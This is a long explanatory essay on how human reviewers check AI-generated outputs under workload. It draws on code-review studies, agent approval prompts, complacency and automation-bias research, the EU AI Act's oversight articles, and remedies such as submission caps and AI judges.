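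Experiments on deadlines usually measure how much people rely on a tool, not how much they check its output. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. Its own experiment gave 20 people one hour to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, and another 20 people four hours. This was done to validate a new measure of reliance, which should be higher in the one-hour group if the earlier studies are right. Because the test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, it is not independent evidence that it does. Someone short of time may also hand more of the writing to an AI and still check the result carefully.

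### Patent examiners and clinicians

Some professions have years of data on both pressure and checking. Naito cites evidence from the economists Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after promotions that give them fewer hours per application.

A promotion lets researchers compare the same examiner's work under different time allowances. Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which should make them faster and better, yet the quality of their grants falls. This suggests that the lost time matters, although a promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor looks at the work.

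An examiner usually refuses a patent because she has found an earlier invention that is too similar. When she searches less, she finds fewer such inventions and grants more patents. The same applies to most review queues, where a reviewer needs a reason to reject an item but not to approve it.

This is good evidence that people check less thoroughly when they have less time per item. It is weaker evidence that the threshold for checking an item rises, because examiners still examine every application and just spend less time on each. The pressure also comes from a fixed time allowance rather than a backlog.

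Clinicians face a similar problem when software interrupts them with warnings and reminders. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians and separated several kinds of load. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder during the same visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. But the amount of work, measured by the number of patients and visits, had no detectable effect.

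These results give the queueing explanation mixed support. The number of patients, which is the closest measure in the data to an arrival rate, made no difference. But reminders within a single visit have to be handled in the same few minutes, and clinicians responded to fewer of them there. Acceptance also doesn't directly measure checking, because a clinician may read a reminder carefully and reject it as wrong for the patient. This could happen more often with patients who trigger many reminders, since they tend to have complicated conditions.

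### Evidence of more work

Many recent studies of AI-written code show that reviewers have more to do. The queueing explanation requires this extra work, but a team could respond to it by letting the queue grow and keeping the same threshold for checking.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines what happened to open-source maintainers, the people who decide which contributions to accept, when their projects adopted GitHub Copilot's automated reviewer. Their workload rose compared with that of maintainers whose projects had not yet adopted it, and their projects received considerably more pull requests in the first month after adoption. The tool was meant to relieve reviewers but apparently attracted more work, an effect the queueing model leaves out because it holds the arrival rate fixed. The study measures maintainers' workload and does not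 establish whether they became more willing to approve changes without reading them.

Each AI-written change may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study of one company by He and colleagues found no extra rounds. But after the company set its target of doubling output, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, and received about 9% more human comments.

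That comparison holds the author, the month and the size of the change constant, and it suggests that reviewers paid no less attention to AI-written code. AI-written changes were also no less likely to get a human review. However, elapsed time is a poor measure of attention, because a change can sit for 20 hours between two comments that took a reviewer five minutes each.

### Evidence that reviewers skip more

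The study by He and colleagues is also the most detailed record of what happens to checking as load rises. It covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and it distinguishes reviews with a written comment from approvals without one. Combining those shares with the growth in volume and in the number of reviewers gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

| Human review received | Share at start | Share at end | Growth in number of changes | Growth per reviewer |
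| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| None | 11% | 32% | 9 times | – |

Nearly all of the additional reviewing consisted of approvals without comment.

This pattern could come from a threshold that rises with load, or from a cruder habit in which each reviewer has the energy for a certain number of careful reviews a month and approves the rest with little checking. A reviewer with a threshold saves careful reviews for the riskiest changes, while one with a monthly quota might give them to whichever changes arrive first. The data from He and colleagues fit both explanations because they don't include a measure of how risky each change looked.

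The threshold might not have moved. Late in the period, the company decided to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so those changes skipped human review even if reviewers had time for them. AI reviewers may also have removed enough risk that more changes fell below the same threshold. But the changes had also become larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, which would normally make them riskier. The review figures are trends at a single company, and He and colleagues do not claim to have isolated their cause.

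Careful reviews did not become faster. At the start, one in ten changes with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The slowest tenth of all changes did speed up again after 2025, but only because the company kept up by sending work around its human reviewers, so fewer changes went through the slow queue.

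If skipping checks had let many more errors through, later repairs should have increased. He and colleagues found that the share of changes reversed stayed stable, and that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging an AI-written change. But they couldn't link a fix to the code it repaired, and their data would not include problems that surfaced months later.

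### Evidence that reviewers skip less

Public projects on GitHub began reviewing a larger share of their agent-written changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the pull requests of 2,860 projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes they merged had no human review. By February 2026, the share without review had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written changes. The median time to merge an agent-written change also rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

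If load alone decided how much people check, this share should have risen as coding agents spread. Early users may have tried agents on small or experimental changes, then become more careful once agents were doing important work. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure reviewers' load, so the result doesn't contradict the model, but it shows that other influences can be stronger.

Their data also provide the best field evidence that people choose what to check by risk. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share varied only from 8% to 14% across types. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as triage by perceived risk. That fits selective verification, although the type of change affects K as well as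 π. An error may be just as likely in a test as in a bug fix but do less harm. The figures show which types of change people skip most often, but not the level of risk at which they start to check.

The result also depends on whether the developer who started an agent counts as an independent reviewer of its code. In a typical project, that developer was the only human involved in 40.1% of agent-written changes, while 21.5% of human-written changes were reviewed only by their own author. Agarwal and colleagues show that independent review looks more common for agent-written code than for human-written code if the agent is treated as the author, but less common if the agent is treated as a tool, because the developer is then approving her own work.

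Other counts are much lower. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests, of which 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had visible human involvement. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent rather than reviews. Such counts probably understate checking, because a developer who reads a change on her own machine and merges it without commenting leaves no record of having checked it. They also don't measure load.

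Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which the same reviewers approved more agent-written code and commented less over time. Growing trust would explain this, but so would a growing workload or an improving AI. Without a record of each reviewer's backlog, the trend isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Developers' own accounts are closer to the queueing explanation. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review. Many described reviewers who skimmed because there was too much to read, which is something like a rise in θ. Others described reviewers who had lost the motivation to review properly after weeks of overload, an effect the model does not include. Agarwal and colleagues treat both explanations as hypotheses, since people who post about code review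 are not a representative sample and may repeat what they have read elsewhere.

### Approval prompts from coding agents

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The agent waits while the user reviews each request, and a user may face hundreds of requests in one session.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. The paper warns that someone who has approved an agent's requests for a long time does not necessarily trust it more, and may just be tired, in a hurry or used to clicking. These are people's own accounts, and clicking through prompts and skipping review probably have different causes. People could click through a familiar prompt even on a quiet day, while skipping review under time pressure is closer to what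 Bartolucci and Vivo describe.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's action went ahead on automatic approval. Some users had turned on a "YOLO mode" that allows every action, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31 reports, some of them among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

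All 290 reports describe something that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval is harmless or how many prompts a user will tolerate before turning them off. They do point to behaviour that the model's threshold doesn't capture. A user who approves a harmless command unread but stops to examine a deletion is verifying selectively. Once she turns on automatic approval, deletions also go through unread, even when she has time to check them.

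## Telling a load effect from complacency or automation bias

A manager who finds that more errors escaped in a busy month will want to know whether the queue was the cause. She can't learn this about her own team from published studies, but she can from her records, if they include a few things that most review logs leave out. A *load effect* is a fall in checking that happens because the queue is long. The alternative explanation is that reviewers trust the AI more than they should. To tell the two apart, she first has to know how much checking would have been right.

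### A missed error does not prove complacency

Some researchers had called people complacent because they missed failures in an automated system. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that this was not enough evidence, because someone with several tasks cannot watch everything and will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To prove complacency, they argued, a researcher has to measure how often the person looked and show that she looked less often than the optimum.

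Suppose a faulty engine gauge shows an abnormal reading for ten seconds and then resets. Steering and fuel also need attention, so the best plan is to check the gauges every 20 seconds, which catches half of the faults. Someone who checks every 40 seconds is complacent and catches a quarter. Someone who checks every ten seconds catches them all but neglects the steering.

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. They warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance).

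In a review queue, the review threshold sets the optimal amount of checking. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, escaped errors nearly doubled when reviewer time became scarcer, even though the reviewer followed the threshold exactly and so was not complacent.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) applied the criterion in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, found the way with the lowest penalty, and compared it with people's behavior in earlier data. When the automation was constantly and highly reliable, people's monitoring had a higher penalty than the optimum, but it became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with complacency.

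A 24-person repeat of the 1993 engine-monitor experiment used an eye tracker and found the same pattern. People with the constantly reliable monitor left the longest gaps between looks. The gaps grew for the first half hour, then shrank towards those of the other groups. If growing trust had caused the poor monitoring, the gaps should have kept growing. Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups either, but with six people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Across all participants, those who trusted the automation more looked less often and caught fewer failures. The experiment therefore weakens the case for slowly growing complacency, but trust may still have contributed to the poor monitoring.

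The sampling model's optimum was also surprising because it didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. Bartolucci and Vivo's rule would give a different answer. In the repeat experiment, the reliable monitor left two failures for people to catch every ten minutes and the unreliable one left seven, so a glance at the unreliable one was more likely to find a failure. Someone who looked less often at the reliable monitor would be complacent under the sampling model but sensible under Bartolucci and Vivo's rule. Anyone who calls a reviewer complacent should be able to say which optimum they are using.

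### Where the explanations overlap

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey defend the concept of complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They agree that complacency needs a standard, but argue that researchers can measure it. They describe it as an active shift of attention from the automated task to competing manual ones, which an observer can record without waiting for a failure. In one simulated process plant, 24 people received fault diagnoses from an automated aid, and researchers measured how much of the available information each person looked up before accepting the advice. The participants verified too little.

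The queueing model predicts something very close to an active shift of attention under load, but Parasuraman and Manzey attribute this shift to excessive trust in the automation, whether or not the person is aware of it.

The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance describes, would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and tolerated it. In 2015, a team of railway workers near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back along a line with trains running. They had walked the same way earlier that day without incident and assumed they could do it again. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor, but Innes-Jones's question leads to a more specific explanation. They seem to have failed to perceive the risk because the uneventful first walk made the second look safer than it was.

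Her distinction applies to a review queue. Perception corresponds to the perceived risk, π, and tolerance to the threshold, π*. A reviewer skips an output when π is below π*, which can happen because π is too low, π* is high, or π has fallen a little and π* has risen a little.

Suppose an output has a true risk of 0.10 and a reviewer's threshold for checking is 0.05 on a quiet day. After months of good results, she estimates the risk at 0.06, but she still checks the output. When the queue gets longer, her threshold rises to 0.08 and she passes the output without checking it. She would have checked it if the queue had been shorter or if she had judged the risk correctly, so it makes little sense to ask whether the queue or her misjudgement was the real cause.

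Automation bias can be easier to separate from load. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides it into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. The weak form resembles a load effect in a review log, because in both cases the reviewer didn't look. A reviewer with the strong form has already spent the time, so a wish to save time doesn't explain the decision.

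Automation bias can also occur without a heavy load. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found it in tasks such as reading heart traces and looking for cancer in scans, even when people had nothing else to do. If reviewers accept wrong outputs when the queue is short and the contradicting evidence is open in front of them, a long queue doesn't explain those errors.

### What each explanation predicts

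The predictions for a load effect follow from the queueing model. The predictions for complacency and automation bias are less firm inferences from the definitions and the laboratory work.

| Change | Load effect | Complacency | Automation bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load rises | Reviewers skip more low- and middle-risk outputs and shorten other checks | Reviewers look less often, perhaps at risky outputs too | Reviewers may accept more wrong outputs |
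| Backlog clears | Checking recovers at once | Checking recovers slowly or not at all | Reviewers still accept wrong outputs |
| Stakes rise | Threshold falls in proportion | Checking may rise, but less reliably | Reviewers may defer less |
| Long run of correct outputs | Checking falls only as far as the true error rate justifies | Checking falls further than that | Reviewers give contrary evidence less weight |
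| Risk differs between outputs | Checking rises steeply around the threshold | Checking depends less on risk | Reviewers accept wrong outputs even when the warning signs are visible |

Managers usually notice the first row, but it is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because all three allow checking to get worse under load. The row on stakes is not much more useful. Parasuraman and Manzey list perceived importance among the factors that affect automation bias, so a biased reviewer may also take more care over a large payment.

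If a long run of correct outputs means the AI has improved, a reviewer should lower her estimate of risk and check less. She is complacent only if she lowers it too far, and a manager can't tell whether she has without an independent measure of the error rate.

The most informative rows are the second and the last, because there a good log can separate load from misplaced trust.

### Collecting the evidence

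For each output, the team needs to log the backlog when the review starts, a risk score from before the review, and the time the reviewer spent checking. Active time on the page is a better measure of checking than the time between opening and approving an output, and a record of which source documents the reviewer opened is better still. The manager should also decide what counts as a check, such as two minutes of activity or one source opened, before seeing the data, because she could get almost any result by choosing the cutoff afterward.

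A machine can produce the risk score, but the score has to rank outputs roughly as reviewers would after a quick look. If the two rankings differ greatly, a reviewer who checks every output above her own risk threshold and none below it will seem to check almost at random. Having reviewers record their own risk estimates for a few weeks would reveal such a mismatch.

The log records what reviewers did but not whether they were right. To find that out, the team needs the random audit of unchecked outputs described earlier, with a separate sample from each risk band. If reviewers estimate a 2% risk of error for a group of outputs and the audit finds errors in 6% of them, the reviewers are too trusting, however long the queue is. The audit should sample quiet and busy periods separately, because an output scored as low-risk in the last week of a quarter may be riskier than one with the same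 score in the second week. Auditors need time set aside for this work and shouldn't know which period an output came from.

The next step is to compare each reviewer's checking in quiet and busy periods, within each risk band. Comparing different reviewers can mislead, because checking affects queue length just as queue length can affect checking. A thorough reviewer works more slowly, so outputs pile up. A manager comparing reviewers might find that those with the longest queues check the most, and conclude that load makes people careful. The same thing happens on a smaller scale within one reviewer's day, when a morning of thorough checks leaves a long queue for the afternoon.

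Varying the load at random avoids this problem. The manager could choose days by coin toss and, on those days, lend the team an extra reviewer or hold back outputs that can wait. Busy periods also bring harder cases, and randomising spreads these about equally across the lighter and heavier days. She should randomise whole days instead of single outputs, since every output in a queue shares the same backlog, and allow time for the previous day's backlog to clear. If she can't do any of this, the next best evidence comes from days when the queue was long because a colleague was ill.

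To identify automation bias, it also helps to look at what reviewers do when nobody is waiting. A reviewer who skips a risky output then isn't saving time for the queue, though she may be saving it for other work, such as writing her own code. Planting errors that a source document plainly contradicts helps too. If a reviewer never opened the document, load and weak automation bias are both possible explanations. If she opened it in a quiet hour and approved the output anyway, she either deferred to the AI or did not understand what she read, and asking her will usually show which.

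### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Two teams review AI-drafted contract summaries. The manager knows from audits that the average risk of error is 0.02 in the low band, 0.10 in the middle band and 0.30 in the high band, in both quiet and busy periods.

| Share of outputs checked | Low risk | Middle risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team A, quiet | 40% | 90% | 98% |
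| Team A, busy | 5% | 45% | 97% |
| Team B, quiet | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Team B, busy | 29% | 34% | 41% |

Load is the likely cause of Team A's fall in checking. The team dropped most of its low-risk checks and half of its middle-risk checks but kept nearly all of its high-risk ones, as reviewers would if they raised their threshold for checking. The manager can test this explanation by tracking the rates after the backlog clears. If they return to 40% for low-risk, 90% for middle-risk and 98% for high-risk outputs within a day or two, complacency is an unlikely cause. If they stay at, say, 15%, 65% and 95% for a month, the reviewers probably got into the habit of checking less during the busy period.

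Team B checks about a third of its outputs however long the queue is, so queue length does not explain its problem. It also passes about 60% of the riskiest outputs unread even when it has time. Complacency would explain this, but so would a daily quota of checks or a risk score that has little to do with what reviewers see. The audit and the reviewers' own estimates would help to separate these explanations.

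In a third possible pattern, checking halves in every band, to 20%, 45% and 49%. Load is clearly involved, but these reviewers are not using risk to decide what to check. They may be tired, or they may check whatever comes first until the day ends. They may also have shifted their attention away from the AI's work, which is how Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency.

The overall rate of checking would have misled the manager. Suppose outputs are 60% low-risk, 30% middle-risk and 10% high-risk in quiet periods, but 30%, 40% and 30% in busy ones. Team A's overall rate then falls only from 61% to 49%, whereas it would have fallen to 26% if the mix had stayed the same. Team B's rises slightly, from about 33% to 35%, so a manager who saw only the overall rates might praise Team B for keeping up its checking under pressure.

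With 100 outputs in each band and period, the 45-point fall in Team A's middle band is far too large to be due to chance. The one-point fall in the high band could reflect a true change anywhere from a five-point fall to a three-point rise, but that is precise enough here because the other bands fell by much more. However, 100 outputs from a single busy afternoon amount to only one observation of a busy period, so the data should come from several busy days.

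### A load effect can still be excessive

Once the manager knows load is the cause, she still has to ask whether Team A reacted too strongly to it. She can apply the Moray–Inagaki criterion here too, using the calculated threshold as the optimum.

A simple estimate of the team's actual threshold is the risk at which it checks half of the outputs. Drawing a straight line between the bands puts this at about 0.036 in quiet periods and 0.12 in busy ones. (Three bands give only a rough figure. More bands would be better.)

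For the calculated threshold, suppose an escaped error costs £1,000, review effectiveness is 2 per hour, utilisation is 80%, and the manager thinks delaying one output by an hour costs £4. On average, three other outputs are waiting in quiet periods and eight in busy ones.

| | Quiet | Busy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of an hour of reviewer time (θ) | £60 | £160 |
| Calculated threshold | 0.03 | 0.08 |
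| Observed threshold | 0.036 | 0.12 |
| Hourly cost of delay that would justify the observed threshold | £4.80 | £6.00 |

In busy periods the team's threshold is 50% higher than it should be, but the difference costs very little. For an output with a risk of 0.10, the right amount of checking in a busy period is about seven minutes, which lowers the expected cost only from £100 to £98. Wrong decisions about whether to check outputs near the threshold always cost little, because that is the point where checking only just pays for itself. The manager's inputs are also uncertain. If an escaped error costs £670 instead of £1,000, the calculated threshold in busy periods is 0.12, which matches the team's.

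If delay really costs £1 an hour, the calculated threshold in busy periods is 0.02, and an output with a risk of 0.10 warrants 48 minutes of checking, which would cut its expected cost from £100 to £52. Team A would still be showing a load effect and no complacency towards the AI, but it would be passing many outputs that it ought to check because it greatly overestimates the cost of delay.

The last row of the table can serve as a test, because reviewers who follow the rule should act on the same cost of delay in both periods. Here £4.80 and £6.00 are close, given how rough the estimates are. The participants in Kremer and de Véricourt's experiment, who responded too weakly to congestion, would seem to put a higher cost on delay in quiet periods than in busy ones. If a team's figure is instead several times higher in busy periods, the queue alone doesn't account for the fall in checking,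 and the manager should also look for fatigue, pressure from above or complacency.

### How the EU AI Act frames the problem

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system.

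Article 14 does not mention workload, the volume of outputs or the time a reviewer has for each. It requires oversight measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and a long queue is arguably part of that context. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in camera footage, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

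Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers "the necessary support", as well as competence, training and authority. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time to check, since someone with ten seconds per decision can hardly oversee effectively. But the Article also leaves organisations free to organise their own resources for oversight, and it sets no minimum.

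These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, and a 2025 document from the Council of the European Union still gives them. The proposal behind the postponement did not amend the content of Articles 9 to 15, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys.

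Making reviewers aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Awareness does nothing against a load effect, because the reviewers haven't misjudged the AI.

Attributing an error to workload instead of automation bias also shifts responsibility from the person who approved the output towards whoever set the pace. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, even if evidence against the system's output was available. They apply this to reports that Israeli military analysts often approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after only a few seconds each. They write that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths are examples of wrongful use or misuse of the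 system, not of automation bias.

Other official documents mention the capacity problem directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among its concerns. The EU Act will require the organisations it covers to keep the logs their high-risk systems generate for at least six months, but it does not require those logs to include the reviewer's backlog or checking time. Unless an organisation adds both, an investigator who finds that a reviewer approved an output without reading it can attribute this to automation bias but will have no data to test that explanation.

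## Choosing a remedy when review capacity is short

A manager who is short of review time can hire reviewers, limit what arrives, give reviewers better tools or have software screen outputs first. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, these remedies change different parts of the two formulas that set the threshold:

θ = c_w λ³q / (2C(C − λτ)²)

π* = θ/(κK)

Hiring raises C, the hours of attention the team supplies, limiting volume lowers λ, the arrival rate, and better tools raise κ, the effectiveness of review. A remedy that changes nothing in either formula does not change the threshold.

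### Three changes to the same queue

The table shows how three changes would affect the example with the riskier mix of outputs, which has a price of 1.316 and a threshold of 0.329. In the second column, reviewers check exactly as before, so the mean time per output stays at 0.831 hours and the second moment at 1.770. In the last three columns, they adjust until price and threshold are consistent again. The figures are new calculations from Bartolucci and Vivo's formulas and inputs, except for the first row's price, threshold and wait, which appear in their paper.

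| Change | Threshold before reviewers adjust | Threshold after | Outputs with an escaped error | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 32% | 1.8 hours |
| 20% more capacity | 0.12 | 0.14 | 14% | 1.0 hours |
| 20% fewer arrivals | 0.10 | 0.13 | 13% | 1.1 hours |
| κ raised from 2 to 3 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.9 hours |

Adding 20% more capacity or cutting arrivals by 20% lowers the threshold by about two thirds, because the delay each check adds to the queue depends on the square of spare capacity. The team starts with 0.38 spare hours per hour. Extra capacity raises that to 0.58, and fewer arrivals raise it to 0.50. Reviewers then use some of the added spare time for checking, so the threshold settles slightly higher than first calculated.

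Reducing arrivals looks better than adding capacity here only because the paper's formula has an extra λ. With the exact starting price and no change in checking, both remedies lower the price by 64%.

Raising κ looks weakest at first and strongest in the end. At an unchanged price, it lowers the threshold only in proportion. But faster checks also take less time and catch more errors that would have come back as rework, so the queue shrinks and the price falls too. (The comparison flatters κ, which rises by half while the others change by a fifth. A 20% rise in κ gives 0.27 before reviewers adjust and 0.18 after.)

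Better tools don't help reviewers who have stopped checking, which the table doesn't show. The riskier mix has a second stable state in which nobody checks anything and rework fills the day. Either of the 20% changes removes that state, but raising κ to 3 does not. A team already stuck there needs more hours or less work before better tools can help.

A cheaper remedy is to lower c_w, the penalty for keeping an output waiting. If a few urgent outputs account for half of that penalty, reviewing them first roughly halves c_w for the rest. A manager can also check whether the deadlines are real.

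Hiring raises C only if it adds to the scarcest group, usually the senior reviewers, who may at first lose time training the new hires. If the load keeps growing, hiring also delays overload for less time than one might hope. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. By the same formula, a 20% increase in capacity postpones it by about eight months.

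### Limiting how much arrives

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried limiting the volume of submissions for its 2027 meeting. It had received about 800 in each of the previous two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and the committee feared there would be too many submissions to discuss meaningfully. Submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50% and 66%. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000. The committee considered 1,200 to 1,600 submissions a reasonable forecast for STOC, and perhaps many more without new rules.

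STOC's *Call for Papers* limited each author to five submissions, with exceptions on request. The public list STOC posted in November 2026 still contained 1,665 papers, more than twice the usual number and slightly above the forecast. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the 99 committee members would have about 17 papers to read.

The cap did not prevent this because it limits the number of papers per author, not the total. A thousand people could still submit 5,000 papers if each wrote five alone. The cap affects only people who would otherwise have put their names on six or more. If most of the growth came from new authors, or from regular authors going from one paper to three, it had little effect. It may still have kept out some papers, since nobody knows how many would have arrived without it.

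STOC also required a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so the committee may have had fewer than 1,665 papers to review. Making the video adds to an author's work, which should lower arrivals, and it lets reviewers learn more from a quick look. They don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This could save many hours, but it could also reject correct results, because a poor talk suggests only that the author doesn't understand the proof, which may still be right.

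A limit on the number of submissions also leaves their size unrestricted. Naito expects applicants who may file only a few patents to put more into each one, and AI makes the extra claims and pages easy to write. The hours needed for review then keep rising while the number of submissions stays level, even if nobody is evading the rule. The preprint server arXiv set a limit of two submissions a month in 2026, and submitters could respond to it in the same way.

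Naito's proposal of August 2026 therefore limits the load on reviewers instead of the number of submissions, and doesn't require anyone to judge content. Each submission gets a score based on things a computer can count, such as claims, pages and cited references. The institution divides each count by the median for past submissions in the same field, replaces any result below 1 with 1, and multiplies the results. An ordinary submission scores 1, and one with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. A submission with ten times the usual claims but very few pages and references scores 10, because the low counts are raised to 1 and so don't offset the extra claims.

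A submission goes straight into the review queue if it has a low score and the submitter is within their allowance. All others take a slower route that requires something extra from the submitter each time. The institution also caps total review time, for instance at 100 hours a week for a group of examiners. Reviewers finish an item only when they have checked it to the required depth, and they leave unfinished items for the following week.

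The cap protects reviewers even if the score is badly wrong, because it applies to the hours they actually work. The backlog can still grow, but the institution makes people wait instead of passing more outputs unchecked, and managers can see the delay. This works only if the required depth of review is firm. If reviewers could shorten their checks, the growing backlog would give them the usual reason to do so.

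The slower route is the weakest part. In Naito's example, the submitter must wait at an office, with proof of identity, for two hours multiplied by a factor that rises with the score. Naito includes the example only to show that such a route is possible and doesn't recommend it, because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away the most. The wait also deters only low-value submissions. If a submission is worth £10,000 to someone whose time costs £30 an hour, and the multiplier is 2, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter them.

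Naito simulated the design 100,000 times with assumed growth rates. Load first exceeded capacity after a median of eight years, compared with five when the institution only improved supervision, and the design lasted longer in 91% of runs. The advantage disappears in most runs if applicants learn to get around the score within about six years. Limiting the number of submissions, without using the score, did worse than improving supervision in 55% of runs and better in 16%, partly because Naito assumes that running the limit takes resources away from review. The limit would be enough if the load per submission didn't grow. None of these figures comes from a real institution, since nobody has tried the design.

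Institutions that must accept what the public sends them may also face legal obstacles to limiting submissions. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that let applicants file at most 25 claims as of right, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after a court challenge. A company whose own AI agents fill the queue doesn't have this problem and can tell the agents to stop producing when the backlog reaches a set number of review hours.

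### Screening outputs with an AI judge

Another option is to have a second AI system reject bad outputs before a person sees them. Lin and Zhang (2026) model this workflow in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*. AI workers produce outputs, an AI judge screens some or all of them, and people review those it accepts or does not screen. An AI worker redoes anything the judge or a person rejects. The aim is to get as many outputs as possible through human review.

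In their main example, 30% of outputs are wrong. The judge rejects 10% of the correct ones and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 outputs, it passes on 63 correct and 6 wrong, and sends back 7 correct and 24 wrong. Reviewers read 69 outputs instead of 100, and 91% of what they read is correct, up from 70%. Each hour of human review therefore yields 30% more approved outputs. But AI workers have to redo the seven correct outputs that the judge rejected, so they must produce 159 outputs for every 100 approved, up from 143 without the judge.

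Whether that is a good trade depends on who is short of time. The example has five AI workers and three judges. Lin and Zhang's formulas give the following results for three sizes of review team:

| Human reviewers | Approved per unit of time, screening everything | Screening nothing | Best mix | Share screened in the best mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 46 | 35 | 46 | 100% |
| 8 | 57 | 56 | 65 | 65% |
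| 10 | 57 | 70 | 70 | 0% |

With five reviewers, review is the bottleneck, and the judge keeps reviewers from having to read bad outputs. With ten, reviewers can read everything the AI workers produce, so the judge's false rejections only waste the workers' time. With eight, the best plan screens about two thirds of outputs, even though this leaves the judges partly idle. Screening more would send more correct outputs back to the AI workers, who are already fully busy, and each one they redo displaces a new output.

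In this example, the organisation should screen every output until the judges reach capacity, at about 6.2 reviewers. Between 6.2 and 7.2 reviewers, it should keep the judges at capacity and send the remaining outputs directly to people. Beyond 7.2, it should gradually reduce screening, stopping at ten reviewers. If AI workers are easy to add, they never become the bottleneck, so the organisation doesn't need to reduce or stop screening. Those last two stages matter more when redoing an output takes a person's time, for example when an engineer has to read the judge's objection and instruct the coding agent again.

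The bottleneck also affects which outputs the judge should see first. Lin and Zhang compare two kinds of task, again with 30% of outputs wrong. The judge is strict on one, rejecting 15% of correct outputs and accepting 10% of wrong ones, and lenient on the other, rejecting 5% of correct outputs and accepting 40% of wrong ones. When reviewers are scarce, the judge should see outputs from the strict task first, because 95% of those it accepts are correct, compared with 85% for the lenient task. When AI workers are scarce, it should see outputs from the lenient task first, because only about 16% of its rejections are mistaken, compared with 28% for the strict task. Between these two cases, the best plan divides the judge's time between the tasks.

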